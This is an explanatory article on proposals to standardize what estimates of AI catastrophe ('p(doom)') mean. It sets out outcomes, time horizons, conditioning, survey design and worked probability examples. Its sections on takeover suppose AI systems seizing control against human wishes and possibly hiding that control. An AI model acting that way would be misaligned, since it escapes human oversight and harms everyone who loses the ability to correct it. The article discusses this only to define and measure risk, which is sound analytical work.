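# Proposals to standardize definitions of AI catastrophe, and the objections to them

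## What an estimate of AI catastrophe has to specify

An estimate of AI catastrophe is a person's probability that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or some comparably lasting disaster. Researchers, executives, forecasters and journalists have published such estimates in growing numbers since 2023, usually as a single percentage, often informally called p(doom). The computer scientist Yann LeCun has given less than 0.01%, and Roman Yampolskiy, also a computer scientist, has given 99.9% or more. Estimates differ partly because people disagree about AI and partly because they answer different questions, leaving the event, the date and the assumptions unstated. Some forecasters and researchers have therefore proposed shared definitions, but critics reply that a shared definition would leave out what particular users need.

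Two methodological terms, operationalization and elicitation, recur in the dispute. An operationalization states a vague event precisely enough that observers could agree whether it happened. "AI ruins everything this century" is too vague, while "Fewer than 5,000 humans are alive on 31 December 2100, and AI systems carried out the killing" comes much closer, although people could still disagree about who did the killing. Forecasting questions usually come with resolution criteria, the rules for later judging the question true or false. Elicitation is the structured collection of probability judgements from people, by survey, interview or tournament (a contest in which many forecasters answer the same questions and the organisers score their answers).

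Even a large survey can use a loose definition of catastrophe. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a web page that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites a 2022 survey of 738 attendees of two machine-learning conferences. Of the respondents, 48% saw at least a 10% chance that AI's outcome would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". Extinction was only an example, so each respondent had to decide what else was bad enough to count.

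### Outcome, horizon, conditions, and whose judgement

Most of the confusion starts with the outcome being estimated. Human extinction is the narrowest outcome. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines it literally, as the disappearance of every living member of *Homo sapiens*, so a surviving population that can no longer reproduce is not yet extinct. Mass death, say of most people alive, is a different event, and a civilization might recover from it. AI takeover means that AI systems gain decisive control over the future against human wishes, whether or not anyone dies. Permanent disempowerment is humanity's lasting loss of meaningful influence over its future. A takeover would cause it, but so might a slow process in which people hand over one decision after another until they can't realistically regain control. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people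 might be prosperous throughout this process.

The broadest category is existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A reader commenting on Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024), an essay on the ambiguity of the term, quoted the philosopher Toby Ord's shorter version, "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Because the loss must be permanent, the category excludes a disaster that kills billions if the survivors can rebuild and still govern themselves, but includes a comfortable future in which humans have irrevocably lost their say. There is a separate dispute over which of these outcomes a shared definition should name.

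Another reader of King's essay imagined a conversation in which two people use p(doom) to mean different things. Alice says hers is 90%, meaning disempowerment. Bob says his is 5%, meaning extinction, and adds that building AI is worth the risk. He also considers disempowerment 95% likely, but finds it acceptable. Alice leaves believing that Bob expects humanity to stay in charge. They nearly agree on how likely disempowerment is, and they never discuss their disagreement about whether it is acceptable.

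An estimate also has to specify what causes the outcome. "Extinction by 2100" includes asteroids and engineered plagues, and an estimate limited to AI has to specify whether it covers people using AI as a weapon or only AI systems acting against human wishes. *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, gives a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with those of its makers) kills or disempowers everyone. It gives a separate chance of about 8% that AI leads to extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways in the near future. If the two do not overlap, their sum is roughly four times the 2.6% that the essay labels p(doom).

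The time horizon is the date or period within which the outcome must occur to count. For a fixed outcome and fixed assumptions, a longer horizon can only raise the probability or leave it unchanged, so a figure with no stated horizon is ambiguous. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reports that the podcaster Lex Fridman puts his p(doom) at about 10%. King notes that Fridman apparently means the chance that AI kills everyone at any point in the indefinite future. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at the AI company Anthropic that works on aligning AI with human intentions, puts the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. The percentages are similar, but the claims are very different because only Hubinger's has a deadline. A horizon may also run from an event instead of a calendar date. One meaning of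 p(doom) that King lists is the chance that, if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, "we die shortly afterwards". AGI is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, though definitions vary.

That last phrase contains a condition as well as a horizon. Conditioning means stating a probability on an assumption, such as that somebody builds AGI, or superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), or that a treaty is in force. The link between a conditional estimate and an unconditional one is the ordinary rule of total probability. Write D for the disaster and A for the arrival of AGI within the horizon:

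P(D) = P(D given A) × P(A) + P(D given no A) × P(no A)

If a catastrophe can happen only with AGI, its unconditional probability is the probability of AGI multiplied by the probability of catastrophe given AGI. Two people who agree on how dangerous AGI would be can therefore give different unconditional estimates because they disagree about how likely AGI is.

An estimate also has to state what it assumes people will do about the risk. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Stop talking about p(doom)* objected that the usual figure is treated like a constant of physics, unaffected by what people do. The chance might be much lower with effective global regulation than with none. An action-conditional probability makes the assumption explicit by giving the probability of the outcome if someone takes a stated action or adopts a stated policy.

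Even then, a listener may not know whose judgement the number expresses. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Independent impression* defines this as a belief formed without deferring to others' beliefs, whereas an all-things-considered belief allows such deference. The entry traces the idea to a blog comment by Rolf Nelson, who complained that there was no accepted term for a person's opinion before factoring in everyone else's.

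Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies much of modern AI, has given both his own estimate and one that takes other people's opinions into account. In 2024 he said that he put the existential threat above 50%, but that he did not usually say so because other people thought it lower, and that allowing for their opinions would give 10 to 20%. The lower range is repeated more often, with different meanings. TechSpot quotes Hinton as giving a 10 to 20% chance that "these things will take over", with no date. The Conversation gives the same range for human extinction within three decades.

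The distinction also matters to anyone who pools answers. Suppose three experts would each say 10% based on their own model, and a fourth, more famous expert would say 50%. The average is 20%. If the first three now move halfway toward their famous colleague, they each report 30% and the average rises to 35%, although nobody has learned anything new about AI. If a survey doesn't specify which kind of belief to report, its readers cannot tell which situation produced the average.

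### One person, four numbers

The following example uses a forecaster whose beliefs stay fixed throughout. She gives a 30% chance to AI takeover by 2100 and thinks a third of takeovers end in human extinction, also by 2100. She gives a further 8% to permanent losses of humanity's potential without takeover or extinction. She gives an 80% chance that somebody builds AGI by 2100 and assumes that AI could not cause extinction without it. She counts every takeover as an existential catastrophe because she expects the loss of control to be permanent.

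| Question put to her | Working | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI cause human extinction by 2100? | one third of 30% | 10% |
| If somebody builds AGI by 2100, will AI cause human extinction by then? | 10% ÷ 80% | 12.5% |
| Will AI take over by 2100? | her stated belief | 30% |
| Will AI cause any existential catastrophe by 2100? | 30% + 8% | 38% |

The division in the second row follows from the definition of conditional probability. She assumes that AI causes extinction only in futures with AGI, so those futures account for 10 of the 80 percentage points she gives to AGI arriving. The addition in the last row is valid because she defined the 8% to exclude takeovers.

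A newspaper could report any of the four figures as her p(doom), and the largest is nearly four times the smallest. The choices also compound. If everything in her 38% required AGI as well, her probability of existential catastrophe given AGI would be 47.5%.

A second forecaster might agree with her that extinction has a 12.5% chance if AGI arrives, but put the chance of AGI by 2100 at only 40%. He would report a 5% chance of extinction where she reports 10%. A reader who saw only those two figures might think he is optimistic about AI safety, although the two forecasters disagree only about how likely AGI is to arrive this century.

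Real estimates also depend on which event is being estimated. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment research at OpenAI, told a podcast that there was "something like a 10-20 percent chance" of an AI takeover with many or most humans dead, as Al-Sibai reports in *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There's a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse*. Lists of p(doom) figures give his estimate as 50%. The two figures are consistent because the higher one is his rough probability that humanity will somehow have irreversibly damaged its prospects within ten years of building powerful AI, a much broader event that need not involve a takeover.

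### Where the term p(doom) came from

The "p" stands for probability. The earliest known use of the term seems to be a May 2009 comment on LessWrong by the programmer Tim Tyler. For more than a decade, the term remained shorthand among LessWrong users and AI researchers. It reached a wider public in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and well-known scientists, including Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, began to warn of catastrophe.

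Definitions of the term still varied as its use spread. In 2025, Axios defined it as the probability that superintelligent AI destroys humanity. The page from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies includes "similarly disastrous outcomes" as well as extinction and does not mention superintelligence. In September 2026, a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, drew more than 110 million views, and Hubinger's public support for it brought the subject to people who had never heard the term. Axios, covering the reaction, described "doom" as a catch-all for several paths to catastrophe. The same article reported Hubinger's figure for extinction within a decade alongside a 25% estimate from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that things would go "really, really badly". Unlike Hubinger's estimate, Amodei's, as quoted, does not specify an outcome or a time horizon.

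### Three strengths of standard

Proposals to standardize such estimates vary widely in how much they require. The weakest is a reporting rule, under which anyone may ask any question but must state the outcome, the time horizon and the conditions. King comes close to this when he advises people to drop the term p(doom) and, with listeners who understand probability, to describe exactly which class of future events they mean. Under a reporting rule, the forecaster in the example could publish any of her four numbers as long as she included those three details.

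The rule adds about a sentence to each estimate and prevents readers from mistaking 38% for a probability of extinction, but it does not make estimates comparable. If one person gives a probability of extinction by 2050 and another gives a probability of takeover by 2100 given AGI, both have followed the rule, but a reader still cannot tell who is more worried. Converting one probability into another requires further beliefs. The 30% could be converted to 10% only because the forecaster had also said how often takeovers end in extinction.

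An intermediate proposal is for every survey to include the same core set of a few questions, perhaps one on extinction by 2100 and one on takeover by 2100, and for its designers to add whatever others they like. Readers could then compare answers to the core questions across surveys and years. However, these questions would take up some of each respondent's time, and people would first have to argue over which ones to include.

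The strongest form of standardization is a common question, worded identically for everyone. The answers can be compared directly, but whatever the question omits goes unrecorded. If it asked about extinction by 2100, the forecaster would answer 10%, and so could someone who thinks extinction is the only lasting harm AI could do. The two would appear to agree, even though the forecaster puts the probability of some kind of existential catastrophe at 38% and the other person puts it at 10%.

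An objection to the common question therefore does not necessarily apply to the reporting rule. For example, a critic might say that a treaty negotiator needs the probability of takeover with a treaty and without one, and that a single unconditional question gives her neither. This is a reason not to confine everyone to the single question, but the negotiator could still follow a reporting rule, which would require her to say whether each of her figures assumes a treaty. The objection has some force against a core set, but only to the extent that the fixed questions displace hers. A critic who holds that probabilities of unprecedented events are meaningless would object to all three proposals.

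Arguments in favour need the same care. Cases where people talk past each other, as Alice and Bob do, support a reporting rule, because labelling each number would have cleared up the confusion. Anyone who wants a common question also has to show that uniform answers are worth more than the answers they would replace.

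## The argument for shared definitions

The case for shared definitions begins with everyday misunderstandings and ends with advice about how people should ask the question. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. People use one phrase, p(doom), for different events.
2. Listeners often don't notice.
3. Nobody can meaningfully compare or average probabilities of different events, or track them over time.
4. Comparison, averaging and tracking are worth having.
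5. Estimates of AI catastrophe should therefore share definitions.

The conclusion could mean a reporting rule, a core set or a common question, and the steps do not all support the same one.

### One phrase, several events

In *Stop talking about p(doom)* (January 2024), Isaac King distinguishes between AI killing us within 5 to 10 years, AI killing us within 80 to 200 years, our dying soon after AGI arrives, our dying soon after superintelligence arrives, and "like 10 other things."

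He also lists disagreements that might explain an answer: whether large language models (the technology behind ChatGPT) can become AGI at all, whether AGI would quickly turn into superintelligence, and whether superintelligence would be hard to align. Doubting that language models can lead to AGI is a reason to give a low figure for the next ten years, but not for a figure conditional on superintelligence. Unless the question specifies the time frame or condition, the answer doesn't show what the person doubts.

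King notes that some people also count nuclear war and climate change. When a reader asked about the absence of risks other than AI, he agreed that they were another source of confusion, because a person worried about bioterrorism could report a high p(doom) and a listener would assume she was worried about AI. King calls his essay "complete speculation" informed by arguments on Twitter, so his list is evidence that these meanings exist, but not of how common each one is.

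In an informal poll on the Effective Altruism Forum, respondents chose the mildest of eleven AGI outcomes that they would still call doom. The outcomes ranged from a catastrophe of suffering to a future in which everyone is much better off but far less equal. About 80% of the 21 respondents did not count disempowerment as doom. The result is very weak evidence about anyone else, because the respondents were self-selected and some probably came from LessWrong. Even in a random sample, 17 people out of 21 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 60% to 92%. Still, the first step of the argument requires only that people differ about what counts as doom, and they differed within one small community that uses the term constantly.

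The definition can greatly change a single person's answer. One respondent, assuming AGI, gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe with mass loss of life and a 60% chance of disempowerment without one. Counting disempowerment raises this person's p(doom) from 15% to 75%.

Paul Christiano's estimates show a similar spread. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* reproduces them: 22% for an AI takeover, 20% for most humans dying within ten years of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and 46% for humanity irreversibly damaging its future within those ten years. The three outcomes overlap, with takeover accounting for 11 of the 20 percentage points for mass death and 22 of the 46 for a damaged future. Another 9 of the 46 come from extinction without a takeover, for instance through more destructive wars, and the remaining 15 cover everything else.

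### Whether listeners notice

Vague statements about AI risk do little harm when listeners can tell they are vague. Someone who hears "I'm worried about AI" knows that it leaves nearly everything open and can ask for details, but "My p(doom) is 40%" sounds like the answer to a definite question. In 2026, a LessWrong critic of the term accepted that short, vague statements are often good enough but objected to ambiguity that people don't realise is there. The critic had met people who put their p(doom) at roughly zero but thought AI might well kill 99.999% of humanity, which few listeners would guess from the number. They didn't count this as doom because the AI would keep a few thousand humans alive for science or for trade with aliens.

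Christiano's case is better evidence than invented dialogues because the confusion actually happened. He had written that he put the risk of losing control of the future to AI at more like 20% than 99.99%. A tweet later gave his p(doom) as 50%. A reader who had seen both asked whether he had found new evidence or whether his beliefs fluctuated from day to day. Christiano answered that he still put the risk of losing control of AI systems at 10 to 20%. He thought the tweet had presented his figure for an irreversibly damaged future as the probability of AI killing everyone. He added that he generally didn't know what people meant by p(doom).

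A reader noticed that Christiano's numbers differed and guessed that he had changed his mind, but the numbers answered different questions. The guess was understandable, since Christiano says elsewhere that he might answer 33% one day and 66% another. Still, it shows how an undefined figure can make a person seem to have changed his mind.

PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values*, compiled by a group that campaigns for a halt to the most dangerous AI development, warns that people use different definitions and often give no time horizon, "which makes comparing a bit difficult". *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, a chart that sorts people by whether they think outside controls on AI can work, also advises caution about direct comparison. Both still present the figures side by side. PauseAI's list also includes an entry with an unambiguous event, death from ten trigger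 pulls at Russian roulette. The chance of dying is about 84% with a six-chamber revolver spun before every pull.

So the claim that listeners don't notice is too strong in general. The case for a reporting rule still holds, and is perhaps stronger, because even a reader who notices can't recover a date or an outcome that the speaker never gave. One reply to the LessWrong critic was that people should define the term when they ask or answer. That is enough in a conversation between two people.

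The ambiguity hardly matters to people who believe an AI takeover would kill everyone within a few years, because they would give extinction, takeover and existential catastrophe nearly the same probability. One commenter on the poll took roughly this view, arguing that people who become powerless, worthless and an obstacle to those in power end up dead, so the intermediate scenarios would not last. But listeners who don't share his belief will still misread his figure unless he says which event he means.

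### What an average of different events means

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the third step explicitly. Sienicki and Sienicki treat extinction, irreversible civilizational collapse and permanent disempowerment as three overlapping endpoints, and hold that estimates with different conditions, horizons or endpoints "cannot be combined directly". A person with enough further information can still combine them.

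Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance of human extinction by 2100 and another gives a 30% chance of AI takeover by 2100. The average is 20%. To see what this average measures, assume that AI can cause extinction only by taking over, and consider three pairs of beliefs that would produce these two forecasts.

| Share of takeovers ending in extinction, according to the first forecaster | Share according to the second | Average probability of extinction | Average probability of takeover |
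|---|---|---|---|
| one third | one third | 10% | 30% |
| all | one tenth | 6.5% | 20% |
| one fifth | all | 20% | 40% |

In the first row, the two forecasters agree about everything, and 20% is not the average for either event. In the second row, 20% happens to be the average for takeover, because the first forecaster also gives takeover 10%. In the third, it is the average for extinction. Someone who knows only the 10% and the 30% cannot tell which row describes the forecasters' actual views.

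The labels help somewhat. Every AI-caused extinction here involves a takeover, so the first forecaster must give takeover at least 10%, and the second can give extinction at most 30%. The average is therefore at least 20% for takeover and at most 20% for extinction. A reporting rule lets readers work out these limits, which they couldn't do from unlabelled figures, but the limits are wide. The average for takeover could be anything from 20% to 65%.

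People attempt these conversions with real estimates. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, said on the podcast *Doom Debates* that his p(doom) was about 12% and his probability of extinction by 2050 at least 9%. A listener divided the second figure by the first and concluded that Buterin thinks doom, if it happens, is at least 75% likely to mean extinction by 2050. The listener thought this far too high and compared it with about 43% for Christiano, calculated by dividing his 20% estimate for most humans dying by his 46% estimate for an irreversibly damaged future.

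To make that comparison, the listener had to adjust Christiano's estimate, which covered the deaths of most humans rather than all. The listener guessed that extinction would follow in at most 70% of such cases, which lowered the estimate to about 30%. The time horizons also differ. If powerful AI arrives in 2045 and kills everyone in 2054, the deaths fall within Christiano's ten years but after Buterin's deadline. The two men may well disagree, as the listener says, but the size of the disagreement depends on guesses about what Christiano believes. Those guesses would be unnecessary if both men had also answered one identically worded question.

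Tracking estimates over time raises the same difficulty, though less severely for a single person. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* follows an article from just over a year earlier in which the same writer gave 3.38%. This is roughly a fivefold rise if both figures refer to the same event. A writer can ensure this by keeping to one definition, whatever definitions other people use. A survey meant to show a trend among hundreds of researchers has to use the same wording each time, since otherwise a change in the question could be mistaken for a change in opinion. For example, the forecaster who gives extinction 10% and existential catastrophe 38% could appear almost four times as worried if the question changed from the first to the second.

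Averages and trends across many people therefore require a core set of fixed questions. The rest of the survey can vary, because two fixed questions in a long survey produce the same averages whatever other questions it includes.

### Whether comparison is worth having

A core set is worth adopting only if somebody uses the comparisons. For one thing, people can use a fixed outcome to find where they disagree. A participant in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting contest, found it frustrating to argue about a well-defined version of p(doom), but learned that the main disagreement was about whether AI would be transformative this century. This is one person's recollection, but the mechanism is plausible. When everyone is discussing the same event, a narrower idea of doom can't explain a low estimate, so people have to look for another reason. Whether shared wording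 also makes them agree is a separate empirical question.

Averaging many people's forecasts of AI catastrophe is useful because their independent errors tend to cancel, but this works only if they all define catastrophe the same way and so are estimating the same thing.

The LessWrong critic was unimpressed by this use, preferring in conversation to learn what other people know rather than average their conclusions. Christiano says that it matters whether the probability of everyone dying is 10%, 50% or 90%, but that the answer makes little difference to his own priorities. These are good reasons for an individual researcher not to spend much time on such figures. They apply less to a government office or a journalist who wants to know what researchers think but cannot talk at length with each of them.

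The argument gives much weaker support to asking everyone the same question. Neither King nor the LessWrong critic tries to show that the benefits of uniform answers would justify losing what they would displace. The critic wants people to withhold simple numbers until they have made the question precise, which amounts to a stricter version of the reporting rule that King comes close to proposing.

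### Agreement on threat models

*Solving the Right Problem* is a systematic review of threat models, meaning accounts of the causal steps by which AI could lead to existential catastrophe. It seeks consensus on these models rather than on wording. Existential Risk Observatory is running the project jointly with the research group MIT FutureTech and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. The organisers argue that researchers, policymakers and safety teams may be working from different or unexamined threat models, which makes it harder to coordinate research, policy and public communication. They have published a protocol in advance and are asking experts to point out missing documents. The review is the first stage of a series of papers, so there is no agreed list of threat models yet.

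The argument for agreeing on threat models resembles the one for shared definitions, since people have trouble coordinating when they discuss different things under one name. Agreement on threat models might also reduce the need for shared definitions. A commenter on King's essay wrote that in some classic scenarios, where one AI system rapidly becomes powerful enough to take over, the chance of doom within a few years of AGI is close to the chance of doom at any time. The commenter thought the distinctions mattered more now because people worry about more kinds of threats.

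But consensus on mechanisms would not make estimates comparable. Two researchers might agree that the most likely danger is a gradual transfer of decisions to AI, with a 40% chance of ending in permanent disempowerment but everybody alive. If only one of them calls that doom, one could report 40% and the other 2%. Conversely, two people could each give a 10% chance of extinction by 2100, one because of terrorists using AI to design a pathogen and the other because of AI takeover. Their figures are comparable, but strict controls on AI-assisted biology would greatly reduce the first and perhaps barely change the second. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore advise examining the pathways behind two assessments before comparing their final probabilities. Readers need a shared definition of the outcome to compare how worried people are, and they also need the threat models to decide what to do about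 it.

### Defences of the loose number

Liron Shapira, the host of *Doom Debates*, regularly asks his guests for their p(doom). He concedes that if nearly everyone gave a figure between 10% and 90%, arguing over whether 30% or 70% was better would waste a discussion. But more than a third of his guests don't accept that range. Some dispute putting a probability on doom at all, and others give figures like 0.1%. He thinks asking may yield only about one bit of information, but an important one.

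His estimate is about right as arithmetic. A bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. If a third of guests fall outside the range and two thirds inside it, learning which group a guest belongs to gives

−(1/3) log₂(1/3) − (2/3) log₂(2/3) ≈ 0.92 bits.

Shapira illustrates its value with a debate between the physicist Max Tegmark, who gave more than 90%, and the policy writer Dean Ball, who gave less than 0.1%. Shapira thinks their policy disagreements largely follow from this gap.

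Whether an estimate stays between 10% and 90% when the definition changes depends on the person. Christiano's 20%, 22% and 46% are all in that range, so a host who heard any of them would place him correctly. Buterin's 12% is also inside the range, but his "at least 9%" for extinction by 2050 may be outside it. Bob, from the imagined conversation about disempowerment, gives extinction 5% and disempowerment 95%, which fall outside the range at opposite ends. People who expect AI to spare a few thousand humans would also sound like optimists if asked about extinction. A definition matters most for people who think extinction and other disasters have very different probabilities, because a loosely defined number is least reliable for them.

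Shapira can ask them what they mean, but the title of his interview *Living with a 50% P(Doom)* gives his own figure with no event or date. The 17.42% article, whose writer had debated him, supplies both: advanced AI killing all of humanity within our lifetimes.

*In partial defence of p(doom)* also treats the number as a way to start a conversation. If an employee at a leading AI company answers below 1%, the writer infers that the employee probably doesn't know the arguments and may explain them. If the employee answers 80%, the writer can skip the explanation and discuss what someone in that job should do. Either way, the writer next asks why, and the reasons matter more than the number. The essay concedes that people mean different things by "p(doom)" and does not recommend spreading the term. It claims only that asking people who already know the term for their number is a slightly faster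 way to find disagreements.

That modest claim is believable, and compatible with a reporting rule. The essay suggests a fuller version of the question: how likely is it that AGI would cause the extinction of humanity? This version names the outcome and the technology. To satisfy the rule, it only needs to add a date and specify whether it assumes that AGI arrives. The essay also shows why such details are useful. It reports Hinton as giving more than a 50% chance that the consequences of his work will kill everyone on the planet, but his figure was for "the existential threat", which may or may not mean everyone dying.

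Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, has defended "p(doom)" as a catchy phrase that gets people to think about existential risk when they would otherwise ignore it. The LessWrong critic replied that other phrases and charts draw attention too, though Mowshowitz may still be right that this one draws more. Its catchiness is a good reason to open a discussion with it, but doesn't justify leaving it undefined once somebody has answered.

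All three defences concern conversation, where people can clear up a misunderstanding in a few minutes by asking another question, but someone averaging several hundred survey responses cannot ask each respondent what they meant by "doom".

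## Which outcome a shared definition should name

Anyone who plans to average hundreds of answers must first choose an event and describe it to the respondents. Three tests help with the choice. An event is observable if informed observers could agree on whether it had happened. It has coverage if it includes the disasters that people fear from AI. It is neutral if people can agree that it happened without first resolving a dispute about values, such as whether it matters that AIs rather than humans settle other galaxies.

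Three imagined futures would each count as a catastrophe under some of the candidate definitions but not others. In the first, AI systems kill nearly everyone but keep a few thousand people alive. In the second, people live long and prosperous lives but have no influence over the world's direction, because they gradually and willingly handed every important decision to AI. In the third, AI systems seize control, leave humanity the solar system and take every other star within reach.

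| Future | Human extinction? | Death of at least a tenth of humanity? | AI takeover? | Loss of most of the future's value? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few thousand survivors | No | Yes | Yes | Most people would say yes |
| Prosperous but powerless | No | No | No, because people gave up control willingly | People disagree |
| Only the solar system | No | No | Yes | People disagree |

### Outcomes that observers could count

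Human extinction is the easiest of these outcomes to describe and would be the easiest for an observer to recognise. But a definition limited to extinction would cover none of the three futures. Under that definition, a forecaster who is certain that AI will kill all but a few thousand people should put the probability of catastrophe at 0%.

A definition that names extinction has to specify when it happens and what dies out. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), points out that humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run out of usable energy, so only an early extinction would be a catastrophe. She also argues that *Homo sapiens* could evolve into another species, or give way to one, without disaster, provided the successors are intelligent and sentient too. Her best version of an extinction definition is therefore "the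 premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life".

This version suits a philosopher better than a survey designer. Suppose AI systems kill every human and keep running factories and launching spacecraft. Intelligent, sentient life has ended only if the AIs are not sentient, and there is no agreed way to tell whether they are. A survey designer can avoid this problem by asking about the literal disappearance of *Homo sapiens*, which is how Sienicki and Sienicki define extinction. Adding a date such as 2100 makes the word "premature" unnecessary.

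The literal question is also neutral about whether extinction would be bad. Greaves notes that some people doubt early extinction would be very bad, for example because they care much more about preventing suffering than about adding happiness, or because of what humans do to other animals. These people can still estimate how likely extinction is, but they might reasonably object if a newspaper printed their estimate as a probability of doom.

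A death toll below 100% improves the coverage, since it takes in the future with a few thousand survivors, but somebody has to pick the number. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a catastrophe meant about 800 million deaths, roughly a tenth of the people alive. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, who surveyed 272 experts, set the line at one million. An AI-designed pathogen that killed 50 million people would be a catastrophe in the survey and not in the tournament. (Legislators set harm thresholds as well, for purposes of their own.)

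A fall in economic output can also be counted, but it is a poor guide to the other two futures. Output might reach record levels in a world where people are prosperous but powerless. A threshold low enough to include every economic collapse would also include a severe depression that ended after a decade. Counting works well for disasters that destroy people or property, but people could lose control without either being destroyed.

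### AI takeover

The LessWrong post *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces Eliezer Yudkowsky's public complaint about p(doom). One commenter on the post defended a replacement, "What's your P(AI takeover)", as a "totally reasonable question", and thought it would be crazy to discuss the risk of takeover without ever giving a bottom-line estimate of it. Another good point in the discussion is that takeover should be separated from extinction and from the loss of all future value because the numbers for these are "pretty different".

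Takeover covers more outcomes than extinction does. It includes those in which a few thousand people survive or the AIs leave humans the solar system, and a forecaster can estimate its likelihood without guessing whether the AIs would choose to spare anyone. It excludes disasters in which people stay in charge of the AI, such as a dictatorship that uses AI to make itself impossible to overthrow. It also excludes futures in which people give up control willingly, even though they end up with no more influence than the victims of a coup.

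Observers might struggle to tell whether a takeover had happened. An open war between AI systems and armies would be obvious, but AI systems might also gain control by making themselves indispensable, and might have good reasons to hide it. Some people therefore ask only about violent takeover, which is much easier to recognise, but this leaves out quiet takeovers.

Whether a definition of AI takeover is neutral depends on its wording. In *My views on doom* (2023), Paul Christiano classes takeover as a kind of bad future in which AI systems govern the world and people failed to build ones that share their values. If AI systems governed in 2100 and had closed every slaughterhouse against the wishes of most people, a vegetarian might think they shared her values, while her neighbour might think they did not share his. The two would agree that AI systems were in charge but disagree about whether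 a takeover, as Christiano defines it, had occurred.

A designer could drop the reference to values and ask whether AI systems hold control that humans could not take back. People would still have to judge whether an attempt that nobody has made would succeed. But the vegetarian and her neighbour could at least look at the same evidence, such as who commands the armed forces and whether anyone can switch the systems off. Takeover defined this way seems the best single compromise among the outcomes considered so far.

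### Loss of the future's value

The broadest candidate covers every future that falls far short of what it might have been. Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, used it in a survey in May 2021. He sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and several other organisations. Both questions, which *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reprints, concerned the chance that the future's overall value would be "drastically less than it could have been". In one, the cause was "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research", and in the other it was AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted or intended.

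Forty-four people replied, about 38% of those asked. For too little research, the median answer was 20% and the mean was about 30%. For AI systems not doing what people intended, the median was 30% and the mean was about 40%. Individual answers ranged from about 2% to 98%.

Some of this spread came from the phrase "drastically less". One respondent, who answered 20% to both questions, explained that the phrase could describe either a world that AI had destroyed or a future far better than the present but not as good as it could have been. The respondent would have given a lower figure for destruction alone and a higher one for any large shortfall, and chose 20% as a compromise. Readers can't work out either figure from that answer.

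Readers of the results then disagreed about how large a loss had to be to count. Bensinger thought that losing one galaxy would not count but that losing a tenth of all reachable galaxies clearly would. One reader replied that a future with 90% of its possible value sounded more like a success, and that other people might read "drastically" as a loss of at least 30% or 50%. Another quoted Toby Ord's view that an existential catastrophe leaves "very little" of humanity's potential. After checking, Bensinger concluded that Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose definition he had echoed, also seemed to mean that only a small fraction remains.

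The threshold can matter a lot. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance to AI failures that destroy 98% of the future's value and a 15% chance to failures that destroy 40% of it. Her answer is 25% if "drastically less" means a loss of at least a tenth, but 10% if it means a loss of at least nine tenths.

Bensinger pointed out that the exact line makes little difference to people who think that an AI failure would nearly always destroy 98% or more. He agreed all the same that he would probably include a number if he ran the survey again. A reader suggested asking instead for the expected fraction of the future's value that would be lost. The forecaster's answer would be

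10% × 98% + 15% × 40% = 15.8%.

Asking people what share of humanity's potential they expect to be lost requires no threshold, but someone certain of losing exactly 15.8% would give the same answer as someone who sees a 15.8% chance of losing everything and no loss otherwise.

A number would make the question clearer but would not make the event observable. To check whether a future had lost 90% of its value, an observer would have to compare it with a future that never happened and know how to value both. People who disagree about whether a larger population is better, or whether AIs can have lives worth living, would reach different conclusions from the same facts.

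Answers also varied with who responded. On the question about AI systems not doing what people intended, MIRI staff gave a mean of 80%, while respondents who named another employer averaged about 28%. A survey of 75 researchers from around the same time used Bostrom's definition and counted any existential catastrophe due to AI, including deliberate misuse. Its answers were lower than those to Bensinger's question, with a median of 10% and a mean of 23%, although one of its organisers thought the broader question should have drawn higher ones.

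The people who ran the two surveys suggested several reasons for the gap between their results. MIRI employed 5 of the 27 people who named an employer in Bensinger's survey and 1 of 43 in the other. Respondents to the other survey also had to pick from a list with fourteen options below 10% and two above 90%, which may have made low answers look normal. Using the same definitions in both surveys would have removed one explanation for the gap, but not these.

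### How 15% can also be 92%

The future in which humanity keeps only the solar system separates p(doom) from existential catastrophe more sharply than the other two. Bostrom's definition, as Greaves quotes it, includes the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development", where "its" refers to Earth-originating intelligent life. Suppose a forecaster divides the possibilities like this:

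- 15%: everyone dies, or the survivors live in misery.
- 77%: humanity flourishes in the solar system, and AI systems take everything else for purposes that have no value.
- 8%: humanity and its descendants keep most of the reachable universe.

She might well say that her p(doom) is 15%. People in the solar system would have far more energy and material than anyone has today, and some people who discuss this future say they would be happy with it. But by Bostrom's definition, her probability of existential catastrophe is 92%, the sum of the first two figures. One LessWrong writer argues more generally that a p(doom) of 20% is compatible with a 90 to 98% probability of existential catastrophe.

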